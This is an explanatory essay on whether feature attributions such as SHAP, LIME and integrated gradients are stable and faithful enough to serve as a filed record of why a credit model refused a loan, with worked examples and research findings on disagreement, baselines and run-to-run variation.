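# Are Feature Attributions Stable Enough to Serve as a Record of Why an AI Decided?

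## What a stored explanation of a decision has to do

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input to an AI model, showing how much that input contributed to one output. Banks and other institutions use these lists to explain decisions about individual people, and may keep them on file as the reason for the decision. A list kept this way is a record of why, meaning a stored statement of the reasons for one past decision, meant for someone who was not there. Attributions can change while the decision they explain stays the same, so it is unclear how far people can rely on such a record.

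Suppose that in 2026 a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The model estimates a 31% risk for one applicant, and the bank refuses the loan because its limit is 20%. The bank's software scores every item in the application, and the bank files the three with the highest scores: card balances close to their limit, a short credit history, and several recent applications for credit. Three years later the applicant, or a court, asks why the bank refused. By then the bank has replaced the model, the analyst who ran the software has left, and only the file remains.

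Lenders work in roughly this way. The American lender Upstart scores each item with SHAP, a family of tools that estimate how much each item contributed to a decision, according to its *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It adds up the scores of items that represent similar concepts, then gives the groups that counted most against the applicant as the reasons in its refusal letter. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI used some method of explanation, and 64% used SHAP.

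### Models, features and scores

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the bank supplies records of past loans and their outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit those outcomes well. Each fixed set of parameters is one model version, and retraining on newer loans produces another. An input feature is one item that goes into the function, such as income or the age of the oldest account. The bank's model outputs a single number, the estimated risk of default. The bank then applies a separate rule, which it chose, to refuse any loan with an estimated risk above 20%.

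Suppose the model's average output across past applicants is 12%. This applicant's 31% is 19 percentage points higher, and an attribution divides those 19 points among the features: 9 for the card balances, 6 for the short credit history, 3 for the recent applications, and 1 for everything else. SHAP tools calculate the split by running the model many times with some features replaced by stand-in values and measuring how the output changes. This calculation doesn't use the 20% limit. If the limit were 35%, the applicant would have got the loan with the same attribution scores, so even a perfect attribution leaves out part of the reason for the refusal.

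An attribution of this sort is a local explanation, which concerns one output, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers asking about their own credit decisions. Neither can replace the other. Income may be the most important feature across a hundred thousand applicants and still have had no effect on the decision about one of them. Feature importance, the most common method in the Bank of England survey at 72%, ranks features for a model in general, so it doesn't explain any particular refusal. It is also a mistake to read a local explanation as a general rule. Sheh (2026) warns in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk at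 a meeting of American insurance regulators, that SHAP's estimates hold for a single case only, and that a slight change in the details can invalidate an explanation of this type.

### Three meanings of "why"

The court and the applicant may be asking different questions. One of them may want to know what in the application moved this model's output. Attributions address this input question directly, but it has more than one form. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists three things an explanation might have to tell an observer: the main factors in the decision, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A list of the top attribution scores addresses the first but does not settle the other two.

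Someone might instead ask the mechanism question, which is what happened inside the model between the input and the output. Sheh illustrates the difficulty with an assistant that orders a pizza for its owner. Asked why, it could answer that pizza was on special offer, that the owner had enjoyed one the day before, or that the owner had eaten pasta the day before and might like a change. Each answer fits the order, and an outside observer usually can't tell which of them, if any, describes how the assistant arrived at it. Sheh calls an account "the explanation" if it tries to reflect the actual process, and "an explanation" if it merely fits the observed behaviour. SHAP provides "an explanation", because it relies only on how the model's output responds to hypothetical inputs.

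Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they point out that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. If a bank files an assurance that its model is "explainable", a later reader therefore can't tell which of these questions the bank can answer.

Justification is a separate question, about what policy or evidence made the refusal right. Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might not be motivated by that and might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, a bank may hold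 excellent evidence that the applicant was a bad risk, even though none of it went into the model.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish describing a machine-learning model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are. They argue that the explanation has to come from the process of developing the model, including the options its builders considered and rejected. In the loan case, that would mean the data linking short credit histories to default and the minutes of the meeting that set the limit at 20%. Improving the attribution will not supply either. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification. This seems right, because the court needs to know what the model relied on before it can judge whether relying on it was fair. Babic and Cohen (2024) are more pessimistic. They think prevailing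 methods often fail to reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision and often cannot support moral or legal judgments.

### Five tests for a record of why

To be useful in three years, a record should pass five tests. They concern what question it answers, whether anyone can recompute it, whether it is faithful, whether a second analyst would agree with it, and whether the party filing it could have manipulated it.

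A reader must be able to tell from the record which question it answers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit example that shows why this matters. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect, giving 2 units to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

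That notice correctly identifies the factors that bore the largest shares of the score, but it is poor advice on what to fix. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem, because Shanklin and colleagues also describe the reverse case. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any credit. A court reading a file headed "reasons for refusal" would have to guess which ranking it contains.

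Somebody must also be able to recompute the record from what the bank stored. For an attribution, this means the model version, the applicant's data exactly as they went in, the stand-in values, and the software settings. The bank may not control all of these. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* found that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that a supplier's update can leave a bank unable to replay an old decision even when the bank has kept all of its own records. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), there is a period of roughly sixteen months in which people in the European Union have a right to an explanation of credit decisions by AI agents, but nobody is legally required to keep the record that explanation would need.

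The record must also be faithful, meaning it must correctly describe how the model produced its output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be assessed for accuracy. A bare list of scores is not a definite claim until someone specifies how to read it, so a record that doesn't specify which question it answers cannot pass this test either.

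Passing the recomputation test is no evidence of faithfulness. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) makes this point ("Determinism is not fidelity") about a credit-risk system in which a language model turns attribution scores into prose, with settings that make it produce the same text every time. The paper proposes three automatic checks: every feature in the text must be among those supplied to the language model, the text must have the direction of each effect right, and it should mention the feature with the largest score. These checks are easy to run and worth having, but they only compare the prose with the scores, so they cannot detect scores that misdescribe the model. Checking the scores themselves is harder because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe, there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

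A second competent analyst, working from the same stored material, should reach a compatible statement, though not necessarily an identical one. If one analyst gives the card balances 9 points and another gives them 8.5, the bank's file is still usable. But if the second analyst's top three factors are income, rent and length of employment, the court can learn something from the file about the first analyst's choices and much less about the refusal.

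Lastly, the party that files the record must not be able to distort it without detection. In the loan case, the bank chooses the method, the stand-in values, and the way of grouping features into reasons, and it also stands to lose if the reasons look bad. It could try a dozen defensible settings and file the most innocent-looking result, which might still be perfectly recomputable. Shanklin and colleagues connect this with the purpose of American refusal notices, which Congress designed partly to discourage discrimination. They argue that if notices need not be faithful, a creditor can disclose an innocuous reason even when a protected characteristic was the real basis for the refusal.

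### What can vary while the decision stays the same

Four things can change the filed reasons without changing the refusal: a different explanation method, another run of the same method, tiny changes to the input, and a different model version. They damage a record in different ways.

Different attribution methods can rank the features of the same application differently. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares such methods on tabular data such as credit files, found that none was best in every setting, and warns against choosing one by reputation. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things and each may measure its own correctly. But a record that omits the method is misleading, because a reader in 2029 would mistake one of several possible answers for the only one.

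Variation between runs cannot be justified in the same way. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit model turns down with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A rerun with the same model and the same application ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. SHAP fills in absent features from a random sample of other people's data, and a new sample can change the ranking. Since Alice's application and the model stay the same, the difference between the lists carries no information about why she was refused. A bank could store the random seed, the number that fixes the sample, so that anyone could reproduce the filed list exactly, but that list would still be only one of many that SHAP could have produced.

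Sensitivity to tiny changes in the input is more ambiguous. If a clerk had entered the applicant's income as 41,250 instead of 41,200, the top three reasons might have changed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this kind of sensitivity among the known limits of explanation techniques. The technique may be at fault, or the model's behaviour may really change abruptly at that point, in which case a steadier explanation would be less faithful. Either way, a bank that stores a rounded or tidied copy of the application may be unable to recompute the reasons it gave, and two nearly identical applicants may receive letters with no reasons in common.

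A change of model version raises a different issue, because the thing being explained has changed. Suppose that in 2029 the bank runs the old application through its new model, which also scores it above the limit, but with income and length of employment as the top features. This would not make the filed reasons wrong, because they concern what moved the 2026 model's output, and the new model doesn't change that. Similarly, if a loan officer retires and the successor would have turned the same person down on other grounds, that doesn't mean the first officer lied.

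Replacing the model can remove the means of checking the record if the bank did not keep the old version. It can also weaken the record as a justification. Training runs can yield several models of similar accuracy that treat individual cases differently, which Hwang and colleagues call model multiplicity. If the bank might as easily have ended up in 2026 with an equally accurate model that relied on other features, the filed reasons remain true of the model that ran, but they are a weak basis for telling the applicant that a short credit history made the loan too risky.

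## How attribution scores are computed and why methods disagree

Attribution methods compare the applicant's file with another, such as a blank application, a typical applicant's file, or a slightly altered copy of the same file. Most methods use a baseline for this comparison, which supplies values for absent features. Someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change which reason ranks first.

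A model with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank's model calculates an applicant's risk points as f = D × H, where D is the applicant's debts in months of income and H is the number of recent applications for credit, which lenders call hard searches. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 5. An applicant with D = 2 and H = 3 scores 6, so the bank refuses them. Both features matter, but the score would be zero if either were zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the 6 points between them.

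### Gradients and integrated gradients

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give formulas for the main families of methods in a common notation. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay put:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For D × H, the slope for D equals H, which is 3, and the slope for H equals D, which is 2, so debts rank first. The gradient needs no baseline, but it depends on the units. If the bank recorded debts in weeks of income instead of months, the slope for D would fall to about 0.7 points per week, and searches would rank first.

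The gradient can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of an output equal to 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises this output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes x look almost irrelevant. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the loan applicant, it assigns 6 to D and 6 to H, a total of 12, although the score is only 6.

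Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with levelling off by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline b to the applicant x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

A feature's score is the amount it changes from the baseline multiplied by its average slope along the way. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant with D = 1 and H = 2, who gets 2 points. The slope for D equals H, which rises from 2 to 3 along the line, so it averages 2.5. D changes by 1, so its score is 2.5. The average slope for H is 1.5, and H also changes by 1, so its score is 1.5. The two scores add up to 4, the difference between the applicant's 6 points and the baseline's 2. Researchers call this property completeness.

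If the analyst instead compares the applicant with someone who has D = 1 and no recent searches, D scores 1.5 and H scores 4.5. If the comparison is a blank application, with both features at zero, each scores 3. Depending on the comparison, the top reason is debts, searches, or a tie between them, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, published in 2016, approximates the model near one applicant with a simpler formula. The software makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple formula g, usually a linear one, that minimises

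Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

The result depends on how the software alters the application. If it adds small random noise to D and H independently, the best linear fit has slopes of 3 and 2, the same as the gradient. If it switches features off, it replaces them with baseline values. With a baseline of zero, the model's outputs for the four possible copies are 0, 0, 0 and 6. No linear formula fits all four exactly, so the scores depend on how the copies are weighted. Without the penalty, equal weights give scores of 3 and 3, while halving a copy's weight for each missing feature gives 4 and 4.

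### Shapley values and the value function

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on how to share the winnings of a cooperative game. For attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the prize. The method first needs a value function v(S), which specifies the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive. With d features, this is

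φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

With the typical applicant (1, 2) as the baseline, v is 2 when neither feature is present, 4 with only D, 3 with only H, and 6 with both. D adds 2 points if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. H adds 1 or 2 points, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Integrated gradients gave the same scores, and the two methods also match for the other two baselines. They don't always match, though. If the model used debts twice, D × D × H, the applicant would score 12, and with a blank application as the baseline, the Shapley values would be 6 and 6 while integrated gradients would give 8 and 4.

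KernelSHAP, a widely used tool, computes Shapley values with a LIME-style fit. Its weights force the fit to match the model's output exactly when all features are present and when none are. An exact calculation for d features needs the model's output for 2ᵈ combinations, or more than a million for 20 features. The software therefore usually samples some of the combinations, which adds random variation to the scores.

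Banks often use a set of past applicants as the baseline instead of a single one. There are then two common ways to fill in an absent feature. A marginal value function draws the feature's value from the whole set, regardless of the present features, while a conditional value function draws it only from past applicants who share the current applicant's values for the present features.

Suppose the set holds four people: one with D = 2 and H = 3, one with D = 1 and H = 3, and two with D = 1 and H = 0. Their average score is 2.25, so there are 3.75 points to divide. The marginal version gives 1.5 points to D and 2.25 to H. The conditional version gives 2.625 to D and 1.125 to H, so D now ranks above H. Everyone in this set with D = 2 also has H = 3, so the conditional version credits D for the information it provides about H.

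Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for nearly all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management because the marginal one runs the model on combinations that don't occur, such as D = 2 with H = 0 in the set of four. The marginal version seems better for a record of why an AI decided, because a conditional score can be large for a feature that the model ignores, and such a feature can't have affected the output. The software's name doesn't always show which version was used. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, offers both a marginal option and one that approximates the conditional version.

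The table collects the results for the one applicant.

| Method | Compared with | Score for D | Score for H | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | 3 | 2 | debts |
| LIME, random noise | nearby copies | 3 | 2 | debts |
| LIME, features switched off, halving weights | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | debts |
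| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | searches |
| Shapley, marginal | four past applicants | 1.5 | 2.25 | searches |
| Shapley, conditional | four past applicants | 2.625 | 1.125 | debts |

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, were the first to systematically measure disagreement on real models. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down.

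Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Four compare the top features of two explanations. They give the share of features that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match in both rank and sign. The other two compare whole rankings, one by correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order. The researchers applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The models classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs.

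For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. Random variation can't explain this, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the scores settled and used every combination of features to calculate the Shapley values for this dataset. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had 20 features instead of seven. For news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position.

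The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected from their formulas, since the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by a distance. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large image regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

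Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people (the paper's introduction says 24), 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which explanation they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7%. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, some said SHAP and LIME were the usual tools for tabular data, and about a third said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is bad for record-keeping, because an explanation that shows a model relying on something it shouldn't will often be surprising.

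The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule or had no way to resolve them. This figure covers only the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and another 36% had no answer. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

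More recent work has found similar variation within a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a neural network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere in the flooded area. They tried three patch sizes and five replacements: the darkest value in the image, the average value of dry land, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels, shuffled.

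In one group of images, with wide rivers and large stretches of water, the dry-land average produced maps in which water supported the prediction and land counted against it. Shuffling the pixels produced the opposite signs. Water looks dark on radar, so replacing a patch of land with the darkest value in effect inserted false water rather than removing information, and the resulting maps marked land as the most important part of the image. A zero in a credit file can have the same effect. A lender may intend zero searches to mean "no information about searches", but the model treats it as an unusually clean record.

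Patch size also mattered, because a large patch mixes the effects of everything it covers. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a 2025 comparison by Pihlgren and Främling, who found that how an image was divided and sampled could affect explanations more than the choice of attribution method. A bank makes a corresponding choice when it decides how to group features into reasons.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

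Choosing a method with good mathematical properties does not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the marginal form of SHAP have both properties, and people often recommend them for that reason.

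The theorem concerns what someone can infer from the scores about how the model would respond to a change. Fix an applicant, a baseline, one feature, and a range around that feature's current value. Then pick any two ways in which the output might respond within the range, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based only on the scores can tell these two responses apart better than guessing. Formally,

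specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a falling output when the output does fall, and specificity is its chance of raising no false alarm when the output rises. Each is the worst case over all the models that might have produced the scores. A coin toss that ignores the scores does equally well.

The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

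The proof can be illustrated with a risk score that depends only on the number of searches. The baseline is an applicant with no searches and a score of 0. In one model, each search adds 2 points, so three searches give a score of 6. In another, two searches give 8, three give 6, and four give 4. Completeness requires the attribution for H to be 6 in both models, because the attribution must equal the total difference from the baseline. Yet a fourth search would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second. The general proof constructs a similar pair of models for any two behaviours and any score, by changing the models' outputs for inputs away from the applicant's.

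The theorem is narrower and more damaging than some later papers suggest. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement is unavoidable. But the theorem doesn't cover every method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can detect perfectly whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change, while SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than chance. The theorem also isn't about disagreement, since it applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients, which agree completely about D × H. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result about ranking correlated features when several different models fit the data.

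The theorem is about worst cases, so attribution methods might do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better or worse than random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

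The theorem applies to a record of why an AI decided because someone with only the record has the scores but not the model. Someone who still has the model can change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output can't change too steeply.

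### The reply that methods answer different questions

Defenders of attribution can accept all these measurements and deny that they show any error. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a way of altering the input. Otherwise the disagreement reflects differences in those choices. In the loan example, "compared with a typical applicant, debts added more" and "compared with someone with no recent searches, searches added more" are both true. On this view, a method that gave the same answer for both comparisons would be wrong.

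Two attributions are comparable only if they also explain the same output. Suppose one analyst explains the risk score and another explains the refusal, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance. Compared with the typical applicant, the first attributes 2.5 points to debts and 1.5 to searches. The second attributes 0.5 to each, because neither change alone would have raised the typical applicant's score above 5 points.

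Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist so that studies state the assumptions behind their scores.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) make the same reply more formally and try to reduce the disagreement. They argue that two explanations of the same kind can differ only because they fill in absent features differently or treat interactions between features differently. They distinguish three measures that treat interactions differently. Raising D alone from 1 to 2 for the typical applicant adds 2 points, which is D's pure effect. Putting D back to 1 in the actual application removes 3 points, which is its full effect. The Shapley value of 2.5 lies between them. All three figures are correct, and they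 differ only because D and H interact.

One method divides the data into regions where interactions or correlations between features are weak. On hourly bike-rental data, for example, it separated working days from other days, because the hour of day affects demand differently on each. For one type of model, a single split reduced the disagreement between pure and full effects to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 4%. Disagreement between marginal and conditional effects fell to 36% and then 11%.

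This is useful for understanding a model but less useful for explaining a refusal. Suppose the region contains only applicants with three searches. Within it the model is 3 × D, and every method agrees about debts. But searches score zero because everyone in the comparison group has the same number, so the methods would agree on a list that leaves out one of the two reasons for the refusal. Herbinger and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth effects may need many regions. D × H is one such smooth effect. Their main experiments do not test whether regions can reconcile two different baselines.

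### Filing one list

The reply is right that most of these disagreements are not contradictions. A file entry can therefore be true if it states the comparison and the method, as in "Compared with an applicant with D = 1 and H = 2, debts account for 2.5 of the 4 extra points, by Shapley value." Anyone with the model can check this entry, but they couldn't check "main reason: debts" alone.

But the reply doesn't help anyone choose settings. Two methods that share an output, a baseline, a value function and a path are nearly the same calculation, and any remaining difference is mostly estimation error. Matching the settings therefore shows that the methods don't contradict each other, but not that the settings suit the purpose. That has to be judged from the applicant's question. Someone who asks why they were refused presumably wants a comparison with people who were accepted, which would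 rule out many baselines, but not enough here. The typical applicant scores 2 and the one with no searches scores 0, so the bank would have accepted both. Yet the reasons come out in opposite orders depending on which of the two is the baseline.

A bank can deal with this in two reasonable ways. It can set one baseline for everybody in its written policy before making any decisions, which also makes it harder to choose a baseline for the convenient reasons it gives. Or it can calculate the scores for several defensible baselines and file only the findings they share. Every row of the table gives both features a positive score, so the bank could file "debts and searches both raised the score", but not a claim about which raised it more. It would still need to list the baselines beside that statement, because the applicant's debts would score −2 compared with someone who had three months' debts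 and one search.

Neither policy gets around the impossibility theorem, since the scores still don't show what would have changed the decision. In this case, running the model twice more does show that. The applicant would have scored 4 with one fewer search and 3 with one month's less debt. Either change alone would have brought the score under the limit of 5, whichever feature the bank had listed first.

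## Variation between runs and between near-identical inputs

Even when a bank uses one method, one baseline policy and one model, its list of reasons can change from one run to the next. The list can also change when the application changes slightly, even if the software uses no random numbers.

### Where the randomness comes from

With d features, computing one exact Shapley value requires going through 2ᵈ⁻¹ subsets of the other features, or 32,768 for an application with 16 features and over 500 million for one with 30. For each subset, the software also has to average the model's output over the background, the set of past applicants used as the baseline. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that the exact calculation is #P-hard for neural networks, so computer scientists don't expect anyone to find a method that is fast in every case.

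KernelSHAP therefore takes two shortcuts. It tries only some of the subsets (2d + 2,048 by default, according to SHAP's documentation), and it usually fills in absent features from a small sample of past applicants. One standard component of SHAP cuts any background sample of more than 100 rows to 100 unless the user raises the limit. In an example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, the software warns that using 455 rows may be slow and suggests sampling or clustering them.

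In the loan model D × H, sampling the background can change the top reason. With all four past applicants, (2, 3), (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 0), in the background, debts scored 1.5 and searches 2.25. If the software draws only the first two, debts score 1.5 and searches score 0. If it draws only the last two, debts score 1.5 and searches score 4.5. Of the six possible pairs, one puts debts first, three put searches first, and two give a tie.

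### How often the lists change

To separate this kind of variation from differences between models, Hwang and colleagues used one random seed to train the model and another to draw the background rows. Changing only the second seed shows how much the explanations vary for a single trained model.

They used two credit datasets, German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features), and two others, on diabetes and income. They trained five types of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (another method that combines many trees), a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate network for tabular data. They explained each test case five times, with 100 background rows each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case.

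The researchers measured disagreement in three ways. The first is the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of scores. The second compares only the top three features, and is 0 if both lists contain the same three, 0.5 if one differs, 0.8 if two differ, and 1 if all three do. The third compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. To judge whether a distance was large, they simulated pairs of explanations that differed by chance. They divided a fixed total at random among the features to get a reference level for scores, and made noisy copies of a shared ranking to get one for ranks. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and used the lowest result as the threshold.

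The threshold for the top three was below 0.5, so a pair exceeded it whenever the two lists differed by even one feature. The percentages can therefore be read as how often the top three changed. For FT-Transformer with randomly drawn rows, this happened in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on diabetes, 24% on income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The distance between scores exceeded its threshold in roughly 0% of the same comparisons. A bank that checked only that distance would conclude that its explanations were stable, even though the reasons in its letters would often change. This can happen because several features have nearly equal scores, so a small shift is enough to reorder them.

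On Give Me Some Credit, the changes affected even the top-ranked feature, which may matter more than a swap between the third and fourth. Two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons, and for 67.7% of borrowers the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. The corresponding figures for German Credit were 4.4% and 8.1%. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could try every subset, and the differences between runs came entirely from the choice of background rows. On both of the large datasets, redrawing those rows changed explanations more than retraining the model did.

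Alice, the applicant whose two lists had no feature in common, is case 187 in German Credit. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two of her five runs produced the same top three:

| Feature | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
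| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Alice is an extreme case. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But a bank that runs the software once can't tell whether an applicant's explanation is stable, and the model's confidence is not a reliable indicator. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit, the explanations for confident predictions were sometimes less stable for several types of model.

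### What the remedies achieve

Many lenders use models built from decision trees, for which sampling subsets is unnecessary. Sarpong and Commey explain that TreeSHAP calculates exact values in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each new feature. Large backgrounds used to be the harder problem. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the computation in the standard library grows with the number of cases multiplied by the number of background rows. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced an algorithm whose computation grows only with their sum. The algorithm explained 3 million cases with 127 features, against 5 million background rows, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

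Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators even for trees, to treat all five model types alike. Their results for trees therefore don't apply to a bank that uses an exact algorithm with its full background. But TreeSHAP is exact only for the background it receives, so if the bank gives it 100 random rows, a different 100 may produce a different list. Rounding errors can also matter. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that Linear TreeSHAP, one of the faster exact algorithms, is numerically unstable.

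Exact calculation is also more practical for neural networks than is commonly thought. On German credit data with 100 background rows, Boetius and colleagues found that trying every subset of features took a median of 9 seconds on one graphics processor. For larger problems, they divide the subsets into groups and prove upper and lower limits on what a feature can add within each group. They then split the groups until the limits are close together or meet. This gave exact scores for a model with 25 features in 316 seconds. For a model with 60 features, it gave limits within 13 seconds, but each score could still be off by up to 10% of the model's output, which may be too much to rank features with similar scores. The method failed to produce tight limits on three other datasets.

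A bank that still has to sample can use more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases eliminated the variation. On German Credit, the top three still changed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks even with the full background, because KernelSHAP was still sampling feature subsets.

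Averaging several runs has much the same effect as enlarging the background. If the software tries every subset, averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives the same scores as one run with all 500 rows. In the loan example, averaging the six possible pairs gives the correct 1.5 and 2.25. Halving the error takes about four times as many rows, and no amount of averaging can separate two features whose exact scores are equal.

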